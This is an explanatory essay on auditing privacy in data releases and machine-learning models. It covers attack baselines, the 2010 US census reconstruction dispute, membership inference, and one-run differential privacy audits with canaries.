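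That reply holds only if the attacker cannot recognise the copied answers. Suppose the copied records also match their targets on every known attribute and no other records do. The attacker can then restrict guesses to those 43% and always be right. The PRC rises to 0.999, and if the baseline stays at 0.7, the anonymity loss coefficient is nearly 1. So an auditor who uses the original-data baseline also has to test selective guessing, or the audit can miss outright copying.

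The two baselines also differ in what they assume attackers know. The same-release baseline assumes the attacker has only the release and a few facts about each target. This is cautious, because everyone who obtains the release has at least that much. The original-data baseline assumes the attacker already knows every general pattern in the data. Francis admits that real attackers may know less, or more if they have a better source. The aim is to set an ideal standard that would respect a person's privacy even if the attacker held everyone else's records. In practice, this higher baseline lets data holders publish more accurate data and avoids the need to anonymise a second dataset without the targets.

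The original-data baseline can be too high when records depend on one another. If a target's twin or duplicate record stays in the data, the predictor may copy the answer from that record. A heavily distorted release tends to hide such connections, so the same-release baseline is less sensitive to them.

Yeom and colleagues considered a standard close to that of Francis and Wagner, in which the attack has to beat the best possible guesser who knows the whole population but has never seen the model. They preferred to compare members with non-members, because a model that has learned a general trend would help an attacker and so might seem to leak. This objection is sound when the baseline is a weak guesser, such as one who always names the most common VKORC1 type, but it is weaker when the baseline is the best possible guesser, who would already know the trend.

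No attack on non-members can do better on average than the best possible guesser with the same facts about them, so an attack on members that beats this guesser must also beat its own results on non-members. The reverse doesn't hold, as the political example shows. Beating the original-data baseline is therefore strong evidence of leakage if the predictor is good, but failing to beat it is weak evidence of safety. The warfarin attack is a likely example, since it was about 3 points better on members than on non-members but about 5 points worse than the model trained to predict VKORC1 directly. Fredrikson and colleagues scored that model on its own training patients, so its 63% may be slightly too high for a non-member baseline.

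The same-release baseline is the right one for an auditor who wants to know what a person's participation changed, because it keeps the method of release fixed and varies only whether the person was in the data. The original-data baseline is more useful to a data holder deciding whether attackers could learn anything from a leak that they could not have worked out from general patterns.

### The 2010 census

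A dispute over the 2010 US census shows how much can depend on the baseline. The Census Bureau had protected its block tables mainly by grouping people and swapping some records between places. To test whether an outsider could undo this, researchers at the bureau used a program to find individual records of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity that were consistent with all the published tables. They then matched these records by block, age and sex to a list of named people, and took each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record.

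In 2019 John Abowd, a senior official at the bureau, reported that the attack had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population, and that matching with public data had correctly identified 17%. The bureau decided to replace its old method with one based on differential privacy for the 2020 census.

These percentages had no baseline. In 2021 Ruggles and Van Riper showed that assigning attributes at random from national statistics gave similar reconstruction quality. Francis and Wagner give the example of an election in which candidate A gets 500 votes and candidate B gets 600. Anyone can reconstruct the full set of ballots by writing down 500 As and 600 Bs, but this doesn't reveal how any particular person voted.

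Random reconstruction doesn't test whether an attacker can guess a named person's race. Abowd published figures on such guesses in 2021, after Alabama sued the Census Bureau. Francis responded the next year with a much simpler attack, which assigns everyone in a block the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity.

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's attack, with public names and addresses | 0.38 | 0.18 |
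| The bureau's attack, with the bureau's own names and addresses | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Majority guess, with correct addresses | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Majority guess, only in blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Recall for the majority guess must mean the share of people for whom it makes a guess, since guesses that are right 75% of the time can't find 98% of the true answers. The bureau's figures may define recall differently, but the majority guess does better under either definition. It makes a guess for 98% of people and is correct for 74% of people, and both numbers are higher than the bureau's 64%.

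Francis concluded that the bureau's attack had shown no vulnerability, because it did no better than guesses based on published facts about neighbourhoods. This was a strong objection to the bureau's evidence, but the majority guess is not a true non-member baseline, because the block's majority includes the target. In a block with one resident, the guess is right only because that person's record is in the table. Removing one person hardly changes the majority in a block of several hundred, but many blocks are small. Francis defended the guess by pointing out that the bureau chose to publish these majorities. Francis and Wagner later rejected that kind of argument as a general rule, because a data holder can't make an inference harmless by deciding to allow it.

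In a new 2023 analysis, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, Abowd and colleagues accepted that correct guesses about people in a block's majority should not count as privacy violations, and concentrated on everyone else. The attack guessed race and ethnicity with 95% precision for those who were the only people of their sex and age group in a block, if the block's tables fitted only one set of records. These guesses covered 0.3% of the population, or about 908,000 people, when the attack used public names and addresses, and 1%, or about 3.3 million, when it used the bureau's own.

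Abowd and colleagues described a full non-member baseline, which would have involved leaving people out and anonymising the census again, but judged that it would take too much computation. They instead compared the attack with random guesses drawn from the mix of races and ethnicities among the people outside each block's majority. Because this mix includes the target, the baseline is too high in some blocks. For example, if only one person is outside the majority, the random guess is always right. Excluding everyone in the majority may also hide some exposure, since the only resident of a block always belongs to its majority.

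Francis sees an error in the other direction and thinks the 2023 figures may still overstate the risk. The attacker knows people's names and addresses, which can be evidence of race and ethnicity. Surnames are especially informative for Asian and Hispanic people, and someone who lives on the side of a block next to a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely to be Black. A baseline predictor that used this information might guess correctly about many of the same people without the census tables. An original-data baseline would be an easier way to test this, because the bureau would not have to anonymise the census again.

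In the paper by Jarmin and colleagues, members of the bureau's staff agree with Francis that general inferences are not breaches. But they want any assessment to treat nearly perfect reconstruction of detailed records as a high risk, because it makes people with unusual combinations of attributes easy to identify. They add that a disclosure can be unlawful even if most of the dataset stays hidden. The counterfactual comparison they favour corresponds to the same-release baseline.

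They also reject the argument that the lack of known breaches shows that weaker protection is enough. An attacker exploiting a breach has no reason to report it, and some organisations that distribute census data forbid users from claiming to have identified anyone.

Francis and Wagner accept that the 2023 attack beat a simple baseline and so, as far as anyone can tell, revealed a meaningful vulnerability. They doubt that this vulnerability poses a meaningful risk, because an attacker would succeed with so few people. Jarmin and colleagues start from the bureau's legal duty, which generally covers every answer people give, however harmless it may seem, and by that standard 908,000 people is a large number.

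## Removing all targets at once

With an original-data baseline, the auditor doesn't have to anonymise a dataset again, but must still predict each target from data that leave that target out. Fitting a separate predictor for every person soon requires a lot of computation. In the comparison of 8,883 attacks, Francis tested an average of 491 people per attack on the release with 20% of its values swapped, so one predictor per person would have required about 4.4 million fits.

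As a shortcut, Francis and Wagner propose removing all the targets together, fitting the baseline predictor once to everyone who remains, and using it to guess each target's hidden attribute. Developers test models on a holdout set in the same way. Francis and Wagner expect the baseline to be "close enough" to the one from removing targets one at a time, and Francis adds the condition that the predictor must not overfit.

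The auditor can remove all targets at once for the baseline predictor, because the auditor chooses that predictor and can pick a method that suits joint removal. This shortcut does not apply to the model or release under audit. The audited model has already been trained on every target's records. If an auditor retrained it once without any of the targets and compared the two versions, each person's result would mix the effect of removing their own records with the effect of removing everyone else's.

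### How far a prediction can shift

Suppose an auditor tests k people in a dataset of n. Removing one target leaves n − 1 people, and removing all of them leaves n − k. For any given target, these two training sets differ only in the other k − 1 targets, and the auditor could get from the larger set to the smaller by deleting those people one at a time. If no single deletion shifts the predictor's score for the target by more than b, the total shift is at most

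(k − 1) · b.

The score might be the predicted probability that a construction worker is a man. The table shows the limit when b = 1/n.

| People in the data | Targets removed | Share removed | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,127 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10,127 | 3,039 | 30% | 0.30 |

With this value of b, the limit is roughly the share of people removed. In the top row, one fit replaces 1,000, and no predicted probability moves by more than a percentage point. The bottom row is the bank customer data on which Francis and Wagner tested their baseline. Its limit of 0.30 is almost useless, since it would allow a probability of 60% to become 30% or 90%. It is also slightly too low, because each deletion can have a larger effect as the data shrink. Setting b to 1 divided by the number of people left at each step raises the limit to 0.36.

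So removing 3,039 customers at once can be justified only by evidence that the predictor is about as accurate with 7,088 records as with 10,126. Francis and Wagner did not remove customers one at a time for comparison.

The value of b depends on the method. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, say that a training method has uniform stability β if removing any one record from any training set changes the loss on any possible record by at most β. They worked out such limits for several standard methods. One is the support vector machine, a classifier that gives positive scores for one label and negative scores for the other. In the version they analysed, removing one of n records shifts any score by at most

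κ² / (2λn),

where κ limits the size of the input records and λ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the model simple.

With κ = 1 and a heavy penalty of λ = 0.5, the limit per removed record is exactly 1/n. With λ = 0.01 it is 50/n, so removing 999 other people from a dataset of 100,000 could shift a score by as much as 0.5, half the distance that the model is trained to keep between each record and the cut-off. In that case, the auditor could remove the targets in blocks of 21, which would bring the maximum shift back to 0.01 and take 48 fits instead of 1,000.

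This result requires a penalty on the squared size of the model. Francis and Wagner's predictors for the bank data used a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, so the formula gives no value of b for them.

The limit also applies to scores, not directly to labels. A predicted label either changes or stays the same. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that uniform stability for labels can therefore only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the method returns the same model whatever the data. But an auditor can use the limit on scores to work out how many labels could change. If scores shift by at most 0.01 and the cut-off is 50%, the guess can change only for targets whose predicted probability is between 49% and 51%. If 2% of targets fall in that range, joint removal changes the baseline's success rate by at most 2 percentage points. With a limit of 0.30, the guess could change for any target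 whose predicted probability is between 20% and 80%.

This assumes the worst case, in which every deletion pushes the score the same way. Suppose a dataset contains 980 male and 20 female construction workers, and a predictor uses the share of men among them to estimate the chance that a construction worker is a man. Removing one woman raises the estimate from 98.0% to 98.1%. Removing 100 workers at random takes out about 98 men and two women, so the estimate stays near 98.0%. But if the auditor chose the 20 women as targets and removed them all, the estimate would rise to 100%.

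Removing all targets at once is therefore much safer for a random sample of people than for a group chosen because its members are alike. The ten men with the same diagnosis are an extreme case, because removing them all leaves no examples from which a predictor could learn the pattern.

### Checking the effect of a smaller training set

An auditor can measure how much the baseline depends on the number of people removed. They first remove a set of targets, fit the predictor and record its precision on those targets. They then remove more people at random, refit the predictor and test it on the same targets. If precision barely changes as the training set shrinks, it would probably barely change if the training set grew back to n − 1. The auditor can check this directly by fitting a separate predictor for each of a hundred or so targets.

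In this invented example, an attack on a release guesses about everyone and is right 90% of the time. Leakage is the attack's improvement over the baseline, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Share of people removed | Baseline precision | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Every row uses the same release and the same attack, but under Francis's threshold of 0.5, the release counts as safe when 10% of people are removed and needs a closer look when 30% are removed.

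The error from removing all targets at once usually overstates the leakage, because a predictor with less data tends to guess worse, which lowers the baseline. Francis and Wagner point out that any computed baseline is a lower bound, since someone might find a better way to predict the attribute. A release that passes with a weakened baseline would therefore normally pass with a stronger one. If a release fails narrowly, the auditor should repeat the test with fewer people removed before concluding that it leaks.

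The software that Francis published in 2025 takes a more cautious approach than the bank example. It removes 1,000 rows or 10% of the data, whichever is smaller, and fits a random forest to the rest. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. If the software needs more targets, it moves on to another block and fits a new forest. By default, the 95% confidence interval for its precision estimates must be no wider than 0.1. In Francis's experiments, this took an average of 412 to 491 targets per attack, so a single block was usually enough.

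Using blocks also removes most of the reason to hold out 30% of the data at once. If the baseline is right about 80% of targets, testing 1,000 of them gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and testing 3,000 reduces it to 1.4. The auditor can get the smaller margin by testing three blocks of 1,000 in turn. This takes three fits, and each predictor is still fitted to 90% of the bank customers.

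### What overfitting has to do with it

Francis's condition that the predictor must not overfit can be stated in terms of the effect of single records. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the expected generalisation gap equals the average change in the loss at a record when that record is replaced in the training data. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) proves a version that also covers methods whose result depends on the order of the records.

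The proof takes only a few steps.

1. Draw a training set S and one new record z′ from the same population.
2. Train a model on S and measure its loss at z′. Since z′ is not in S, the average of this loss over many draws is the expected loss on new records.
3. Put z′ into S in place of one of the original records, retrain, and measure the loss at z′ again. Now z′ is an ordinary training record, so the average is the expected loss on training records.
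4. Subtract. The difference between the two averages is the expected generalisation gap, and it is also the average effect of putting z′ into the training data.

If the CIFAR-10 classifier's gap of 0.121 is typical of its training procedure, including a picture makes the classifier about 12 percentage points more likely, on average, to label that picture correctly. Feldman proved the corresponding result for removing a record without replacing it, which is why the average memorisation score is so close to the gap. The two differ slightly because removal leaves n − 1 records instead of n.

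If a predictor does not overfit, a person's own record has little average effect on the prediction about that person. But joint removal depends on how much the *other* targets' records affect that prediction, because the target's own record is missing whether the auditor removes only that target or all targets at once.

A nearest-neighbour predictor, which copies the hidden attribute from the record most similar to the target, shows the difference. If no two people share the same known attributes, each record is its own nearest neighbour, so the predictor is always right on its training data and severely overfitted. Yet once a target has been removed, removing the other targets too changes its prediction only if its nearest neighbour is one of them. If the auditor removes a random 1,000 of 100,000 people, about 1% of targets lose their nearest neighbour this way, and their next-nearest neighbours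 may well have the same value.

By contrast, a predictor that relies on the pattern among the ten men with cancer doesn't overfit, because it can guess each man's diagnosis almost as well without his record as with it. Yet removing all ten records would change the prediction completely. A lack of overfitting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for joint removal to work. Checking for overfitting is a reasonable rule of thumb, because methods that follow single records closely also tend to react to other people's records, but the test with different training-set sizes gives better evidence.

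### What a small average can hide

Overfitting reflects the average effect of including a single record. If including a record has an effect of 0.9 for 1% of people and no effect for anyone else, the average is 0.009. In a dataset of 100,000 people, the model would have memorised the records of 1,000 almost completely, but its generalisation gap would be below one percentage point. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out, although negative effects are rare in practice.

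This matters little for a baseline predictor, because its success rate is an average over many targets. If joint removal changes the guess for one target in 100, that rate moves by at most one percentage point. But it matters a great deal for the model under audit, because those 1,000 people are the ones the audit is supposed to find. A small gap therefore doesn't justify skipping individual tests of that model.

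Yeom and colleagues had to construct a malicious training procedure to show that a model can generalise well and still reveal which records it was trained on. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in ordinary neural networks whose accuracy was less than one percentage point higher on training records than on test records.

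They first looked for people or images that were likely to be exposed, selecting records that would probably have no close neighbour in the training set. To judge which records were similar, they trained reference models on other data from the same population and used the models' internal outputs. For each selected record, they then compared the audited model's loss with the losses of reference models trained without that record. The attack guessed "member" if a loss as low as the audited model's would occur less than 1% of the time without the record.

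Long and colleagues ran the attack against 100 models, each trained on half of the available records, so that every selected record was in the training sets of 50 models.

| Data | Records selected | "Member" guesses when the record was in | "Member" guesses when it was out | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 of 20,000 | 591 of 800 | 42 of 800 | 93% |
| Adult (personal and income data) | 13 of 20,000 | 34 of 650 | 12 of 650 | 74% |
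| Breast cancer samples | 5 of 200 | 8 of 250 | 1 of 250 | 89% |

The digits provide strong evidence because, even with a stricter threshold, the attack found 195 of the 800 cases with no false positives. The results for the other two datasets are much weaker, and the figure for the cancer samples is based on only nine guesses. All the precision figures also depend on half of the people tested being members, so they would be lower in a population with few members.

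The 16 digits barely affect the generalisation gap. About eight of them are in any one training set of 10,000 images, so even complete memorisation would add at most 0.0008 to the gap.

Long and colleagues also varied the length of training. With a tenth of the usual training, accuracy on the digits was 97% for training images and 96% for test images. With the full amount, it was 99% and 98%. The gap between training and test accuracy was about one point both times, but the share of cases in which the attack found a selected member rose from 6% to 74%. The two tests selected different numbers of images, which may account for some of the difference.

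A penalty on large parameters, a common defence against overfitting, protected most of the exposed images but not all. Under looser selection rules, 52 images qualified as targets without the penalty and only one with it. The attack still detected that image in 55% of the models trained on it, with no false positives.

Another of their tests is relevant to how records affect predictions about other people. For one person in Adult, the attackers detected nothing at the 1% threshold when they queried the models on that person's own record. When they instead combined the answers to 15 artificial queries, they detected the person in seven of the 50 models trained on the record, again with no false positives. The test covers only one person, but it shows that an auditor who checks only the target's own record can miss that record's effect on the model's other predictions.

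### Rare groups

A model can be accurate and still be strongly affected by single records because, as Feldman argued, an accurate model has to memorise the only example of a subgroup in case the subgroup appears again. In Feldman's calculation with 50,000 possible subgroups, the frequency of each subgroup is inversely proportional to its rank, and each unique record that a model fails to fit adds an average of about 0.47/n to its error rate. If every unique record came from the rarest subgroup, the increase would be only about 0.09/n. The average is higher because some unique records come from more common subgroups. The same reasoning applies to records that may be mislabelled. If the data contain many similar records, the model can learn the right label from them and does not need to memorise the wrong one. If the record is the only one of its kind, its label is usually still the best guess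 available.

Francis and Wagner want the baseline predictor to make the best possible guess about an outsider without depending on any single record. Feldman's argument implies that these aims conflict for people from rare subgroups, because the only useful evidence about such a person may be one other record.

Francis measured an effect of this kind in 2025. With its default settings, the random forest could split the data until a group contained a single record. To prevent overfitting, Francis changed several settings, including one that required at least ten records in every group, and tested the forest on people with uncommon values of the hidden attribute. Baseline precision fell by about 10%. This would make the measured leakage too high by a corresponding amount, as would removing too many people.

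Joint removal can also remove the only record that would have helped the baseline with a given target. If a target has a single counterpart in the data and the auditor chooses targets at random, the chance that the counterpart is also a target is about equal to the share of people removed. That is 1% when the auditor removes 1,000 of 100,000 people, but 30% for the bank data. The effect may not show in an overall precision figure, because people with so few counterparts are a small part of most samples. An auditor who cares about a rare group should check the baseline for that group separately, and remove its members one at a time if there are only a few.

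### Removing the most exposed people

If a few people are much more exposed than the rest, a data holder might consider deleting their records and retraining the model. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and used the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to measure how exposed each image was. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

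| Images under attack | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the deletion | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images, before the deletion | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 images, after the deletion | 0.6% |

After the deletion, the remaining images became about six times as easy to detect. If each image's exposure were a fixed property of that image, the attack's success would have fallen to 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues compare the effect to an onion, in which removing one layer exposes the next.

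Carlini and colleagues ruled out three simple explanations. The scores were not just noise, since two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because deleting 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged. To test whether the deletion had freed up room in the model to memorise other images, they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from another collection. The remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed just as exposed.

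The best explanation is that unusual images partly hide others like them, just as one woman's record in the construction data partly hides another's. Carlini and colleagues looked at ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding any with duplicates in the data. LiRA's average advantage against them rose from 0.42 before the deletion to 0.80 after it. Deleting only the 25 images that most affected each one's exposure raised the advantage by 0.22, more than half the full increase. For ten randomly chosen images, the same procedure raised it by only 0.08.

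When an auditor removes all targets at once, the choice of targets matters as much as their number. Deleting a random tenth of the images hardly changed the attack's overall success, but deleting the most exposed tenth changed it a great deal. Auditors often choose outliers as targets because they expect them to be at risk. A model retrained without all of those outliers would be a poor guide to what happens when only one is missing. An auditor who decides by coin flip which records to train on can test many people in one run without assuming that their effects are small, but the results still depend on who else is in the data.

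Low exposure can also be temporary. People who learn that a model exposes them may ask the company to delete their records, and each deletion can expose someone the audit had found safe. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this by arranging the deletion of the records that hide a chosen target. A data holder who retrains a model after such requests therefore needs to retest the people who remain, including those with low scores in the original audit.

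## Including many records at random in one training run

When an auditor removes a thousand targets at once, each result is reliable only if removing the other 999 barely affects it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) avoid this condition in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* by flipping a separate coin for each record to decide whether to include it. They then train one model and see how many of the coin flips they can guess from it. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε for the training procedure.

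To test for leakage, auditors flip a coin to decide whether to train on each of a set of records, which they call canaries. A canary can be a real person's record or an artificial one that is easy to detect, such as a photo with the wrong label.

### The audit step by step

1. Choose m canaries. The other training records stay in the data throughout.
2. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data.
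3. Train the model once.
4. Give each canary a score that tends to be higher if the model trained on it, such as how far its loss fell during training.
5. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest. Make no guess about the rest.
6. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that this count rules out.

Skipping the canaries in the middle helps because guesses about them would be little better than chance.

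The leave-one-out membership game tests one target over many training runs, so 1,000 guesses take 1,000 runs. Including many canaries at random lets the auditor make all 1,000 guesses from one run. However, the finished model is trained without about half the canaries, and artificial canaries can make it less accurate. Before training, the auditor also has to decide at random which canaries to include, a requirement that *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) tries to remove.

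### Why the guesses can be counted together

All the guesses come from the same model, so they are not independent. Earlier auditors who tested many records in one run had to assume that the guesses were independent.

Treating the canaries as a group avoids that assumption, but differential privacy allows the data of 1,000 people together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(1000ε). At ε = 1, that limit is far too loose for any audit to detect a violation. Steinke and colleagues get a much tighter limit by using the coins' independence. Their argument for δ = 0 is as follows.

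1. Before seeing the model, the auditor gives each canary a 50% chance of being in the training data.
2. Pick one canary and suppose the auditor knows how all the other coins landed. Differential privacy says that the observed model is at most e^ε times as likely with this canary as without it, and the reverse.
3. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the model can raise the probability of "in" or "out" from 1/2 to at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).
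4. Now go through the guesses one at a time. Each has at most this chance of being right, whatever happened with the earlier ones.

The number of correct guesses therefore can't do better than a binomial distribution, here the number of heads in independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). That probability is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. No tighter limit can hold for every procedure, because randomised response reaches this one exactly. It publishes the true result of each record's inclusion coin with the same probability, and the false result otherwise.

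The argument holds even if the model overfits. If the model memorises every canary, the auditor guesses more coins correctly and the bound goes up, as it should. The canaries may also affect one another's scores. This can make the guesses less accurate and the bound too low, but the bound is still valid.

When δ is above zero, the auditor must allow for a small chance that the procedure reveals many answers at once. Steinke and colleagues find that this allowance grows with the number of canaries, so it can noticeably weaken the bound.

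### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises ε = 1 and an auditor makes 1,000 guesses. Ignoring δ, the promise implies that on average at most 731 guesses will be right. The auditor also has to allow for luck. If the promise is true and r is the number of guesses, there is at most a 5% chance that the number of correct guesses reaches

r · e^ε/(e^ε + 1) + √(½ · r · ln(1/0.05)).

For r = 1,000 and ε = 1, this is 731.1 + 38.7 = 769.8, so the auditor can reject the promise at the 95% confidence level if 770 or more guesses are right. This cut-off is slightly higher than necessary, and an exact binomial calculation puts it at about 755.

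More guesses give a higher bound even if the share of correct ones stays the same, because luck is less likely to explain the result. The table uses the exact calculation.

| Guesses | Correct | Lower bound on ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 770 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 7,700 | 1.17 |

With unlimited guesses, the bound would approach ln(0.77/0.23), or 1.21.

### The original results

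Steinke and colleagues tested their audit on DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD limits the size of every record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001.

| ε guaranteed by theory | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
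| Lower bound from one run | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. No earlier audit had obtained bounds like these from a single run, although newer audits have improved on them. The real confidence is somewhat below the stated 95%, because Steinke and colleagues tried different numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result. They note that choosing the number of guesses on separate data would solve this.

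A bound of 1.8 means that the procedure leaked at least that much about these canaries, unless the auditor was unusually lucky. Like any audit result, it doesn't confirm the promised ε of 4, and a low bound is not evidence that a model is safe.

In these tests, the auditor also saw every intermediate model and could insert artificial gradients, each affecting a single parameter that no other canary touched. When the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, adding ordinary training records made the bound much lower. Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the extra records protected the canaries or the attack was too weak to detect the canaries.

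Even in an idealised test with no neural network, the audit's best lower bound on ε was 2.68, well below the true value of 4.38. For each of 100,000 canaries, the test released +1 or −1, depending on the coin flip, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best bound came from 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 were correct. It was the best because more guesses would have been less accurate and fewer would have left more room for luck.

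### When one run cannot reach the true ε

An auditor who retrains a model enough times, with and without the most revealing record, will eventually get close to the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that a one-run audit may never get close, even with the best possible canaries and guesses. They explain why using three simple procedures that do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, but for which an auditor with one run can do little better than chance.

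- **Name and Shame** publishes one record chosen at random. The auditor learns one coin for certain and nothing about the others. A single correct guess proves nothing, since luck alone would produce it half the time. Even with no leakage at all, an auditor needs five correct guesses out of five before luck becomes an unlikely explanation at the 95% level.
- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, then 99% of one-run audits will see nothing.
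- **XOR** treats each record as a 0 or a 1 and publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the last. An auditor who knows none of the coins learns nothing about any particular one.

Differential privacy protects even the most exposed record, in the most revealing output, against an attacker who knows everyone else's data. In a one-run audit, the auditor sees only one output, probably a typical one, and has to guess whether each of many canaries was included without knowing which others were. Skipping uncertain guesses helps only if enough canaries are highly exposed. Keinan and colleagues prove that the bound can approach the true ε only if the number of canaries with nearly the maximum exposure keeps growing as the auditor adds more canaries.

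This test badly underestimates the privacy loss from publishing an ordinary count. Suppose each of 1,000 canaries adds 1 to a published total if it is included, and the total is 503. An auditor who guesses "in" for every canary is right only 50.3% of the time. Yet publishing an exact count violates differential privacy for every finite ε, as in the case of the ten men with cancer.

### Why adding canaries stops helping

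Individual canaries are hard to detect from the count because they all affect the same number. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, call this interference and describe two ways it weakens an audit. It makes each guess less accurate, because the other coins act as noise. It can also make the errors correlated, so that 1,000 guesses provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

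Suppose a release consists of 1,000 totals, each with its own random noise. An auditor can assign one canary to each total and use that total to guess the result of the canary's coin flip. With 100,000 canaries, each total would depend on 100 coin flips, but the release would still contain only 1,000 independent draws of noise. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a one-run audit needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries, and enough canaries to rule out luck. An auditor would need many runs to audit a release with only a few totals.

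Keinan and colleagues found that some interference between canaries can be worth accepting. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters and a theoretical ε of 2, and always made 100 guesses. With one canary per parameter, the average bound on ε was 0.49. With eight, it was 0.62, because the auditor could choose the 100 most extreme scores from 8,000 canaries instead of 1,000. Beyond a certain number of canaries, interference outweighed this benefit. Even the higher bound was less than a third of the theoretical ε.

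Keinan and colleagues also propose an adaptive audit that reduces the problem. After each guess, the auditor learns how that coin landed and can use the result in later guesses. For example, if the total for two canaries is 1 and the auditor learns that one was included, the other must have been left out. The audit remains valid because the limit on each guess already applies to someone who knows the earlier coins. In a simplified, single-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive one kept improving. Nobody has yet shown how much it helps with a full training run on real data.

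When Steinke and colleagues audited a real network using only images as canaries and looking only at the final model, the bound first rose and then fell as they added more canaries. They suggest that the model did not have enough capacity to memorise them all.

### Choosing canaries that interfere less

Similar images can make one another harder to detect, as Carlini and colleagues found when they deleted the most exposed images from CIFAR-10. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBIS, a method that aims to choose canaries without this problem. IBIS uses influence estimates to select training images that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. It then adjusts the pixels to make these canaries easier to detect, with a penalty if the model represents two of them similarly.

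Dagréou and colleagues measured interference by checking how much the effect of including a canary depended on which other canaries were in the training data. The penalty reduced this variation about tenfold. It also let the attack find 31% of the included canaries, up from 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Canaries | Found on CIFAR-10 | Found on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 5% | 6% |
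| Random images with wrong labels | 22% | 33% |
| IBIS | 31% | 35% |

These are averages over 15 runs, all at a false positive rate of 5%. A single audit can do much worse. On CIFAR-10, IBIS's lowest result was 17%.

The top row shows that a low result can be misleading. The attack on random CIFAR-10 images finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members, which is no better than guessing. An auditor who tested only those images would have found no leakage. With the IBIS canaries, the same kind of model gives a raw estimate of ln(0.31/0.05), or about 1.8, before allowing for chance. A few of the random images may still be highly exposed, since the test averages over all of them.

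Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, had already shown that designing canaries can more than double the lower bound on ε in some settings. They designed their canaries on a small model without differential privacy, but the canaries also worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD. Designing them took 96 to 120 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.2 hours for IBIS. Dagréou and colleagues found twice as many members with their own canaries (31% versus 15%), but the two methods gave similar lower bounds on ε for differentially private training. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that one-run audits still detect less than audits with many runs.

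Canaries can also be too conspicuous. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* tested a defence with 500 wrongly labelled images as canaries. The defence filtered out about 75% of them, and the lower bound fell substantially. The drop reflects real protection for the filtered canaries, because a model can't memorise records it wasn't trained on. But it is little evidence of how well the defence protects a correctly labelled record that passes through the filter.

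### Using more of the information in the scores

The original audit turns each score into a guess and compares the number of correct guesses with a single value of ε. Newer audits get higher bounds from the same training run by using more information.

One approach is to test a whole trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate that an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. The curve for normally distributed noise has a known shape, so ordinary guesses also provide evidence about rare, very revealing outputs. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri used such curves in an audit where they paired up the canaries, trained on one from each pair, and guessed which one it was. Xiang and colleagues used them to get nearly exact bounds in idealised tests without interference, in some cases with about a tenth as many canaries as the original audit needed.

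Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, extended this approach to guesses that depend on one another. They also accounted for the auditor keeping only the guesses with the most extreme scores, which should be more accurate than the rest. Steinke and colleagues had to balance the number of guesses against their accuracy, but the newer experiments suggest that this trade-off comes from the older analysis rather than a basic limit of one-run audits.

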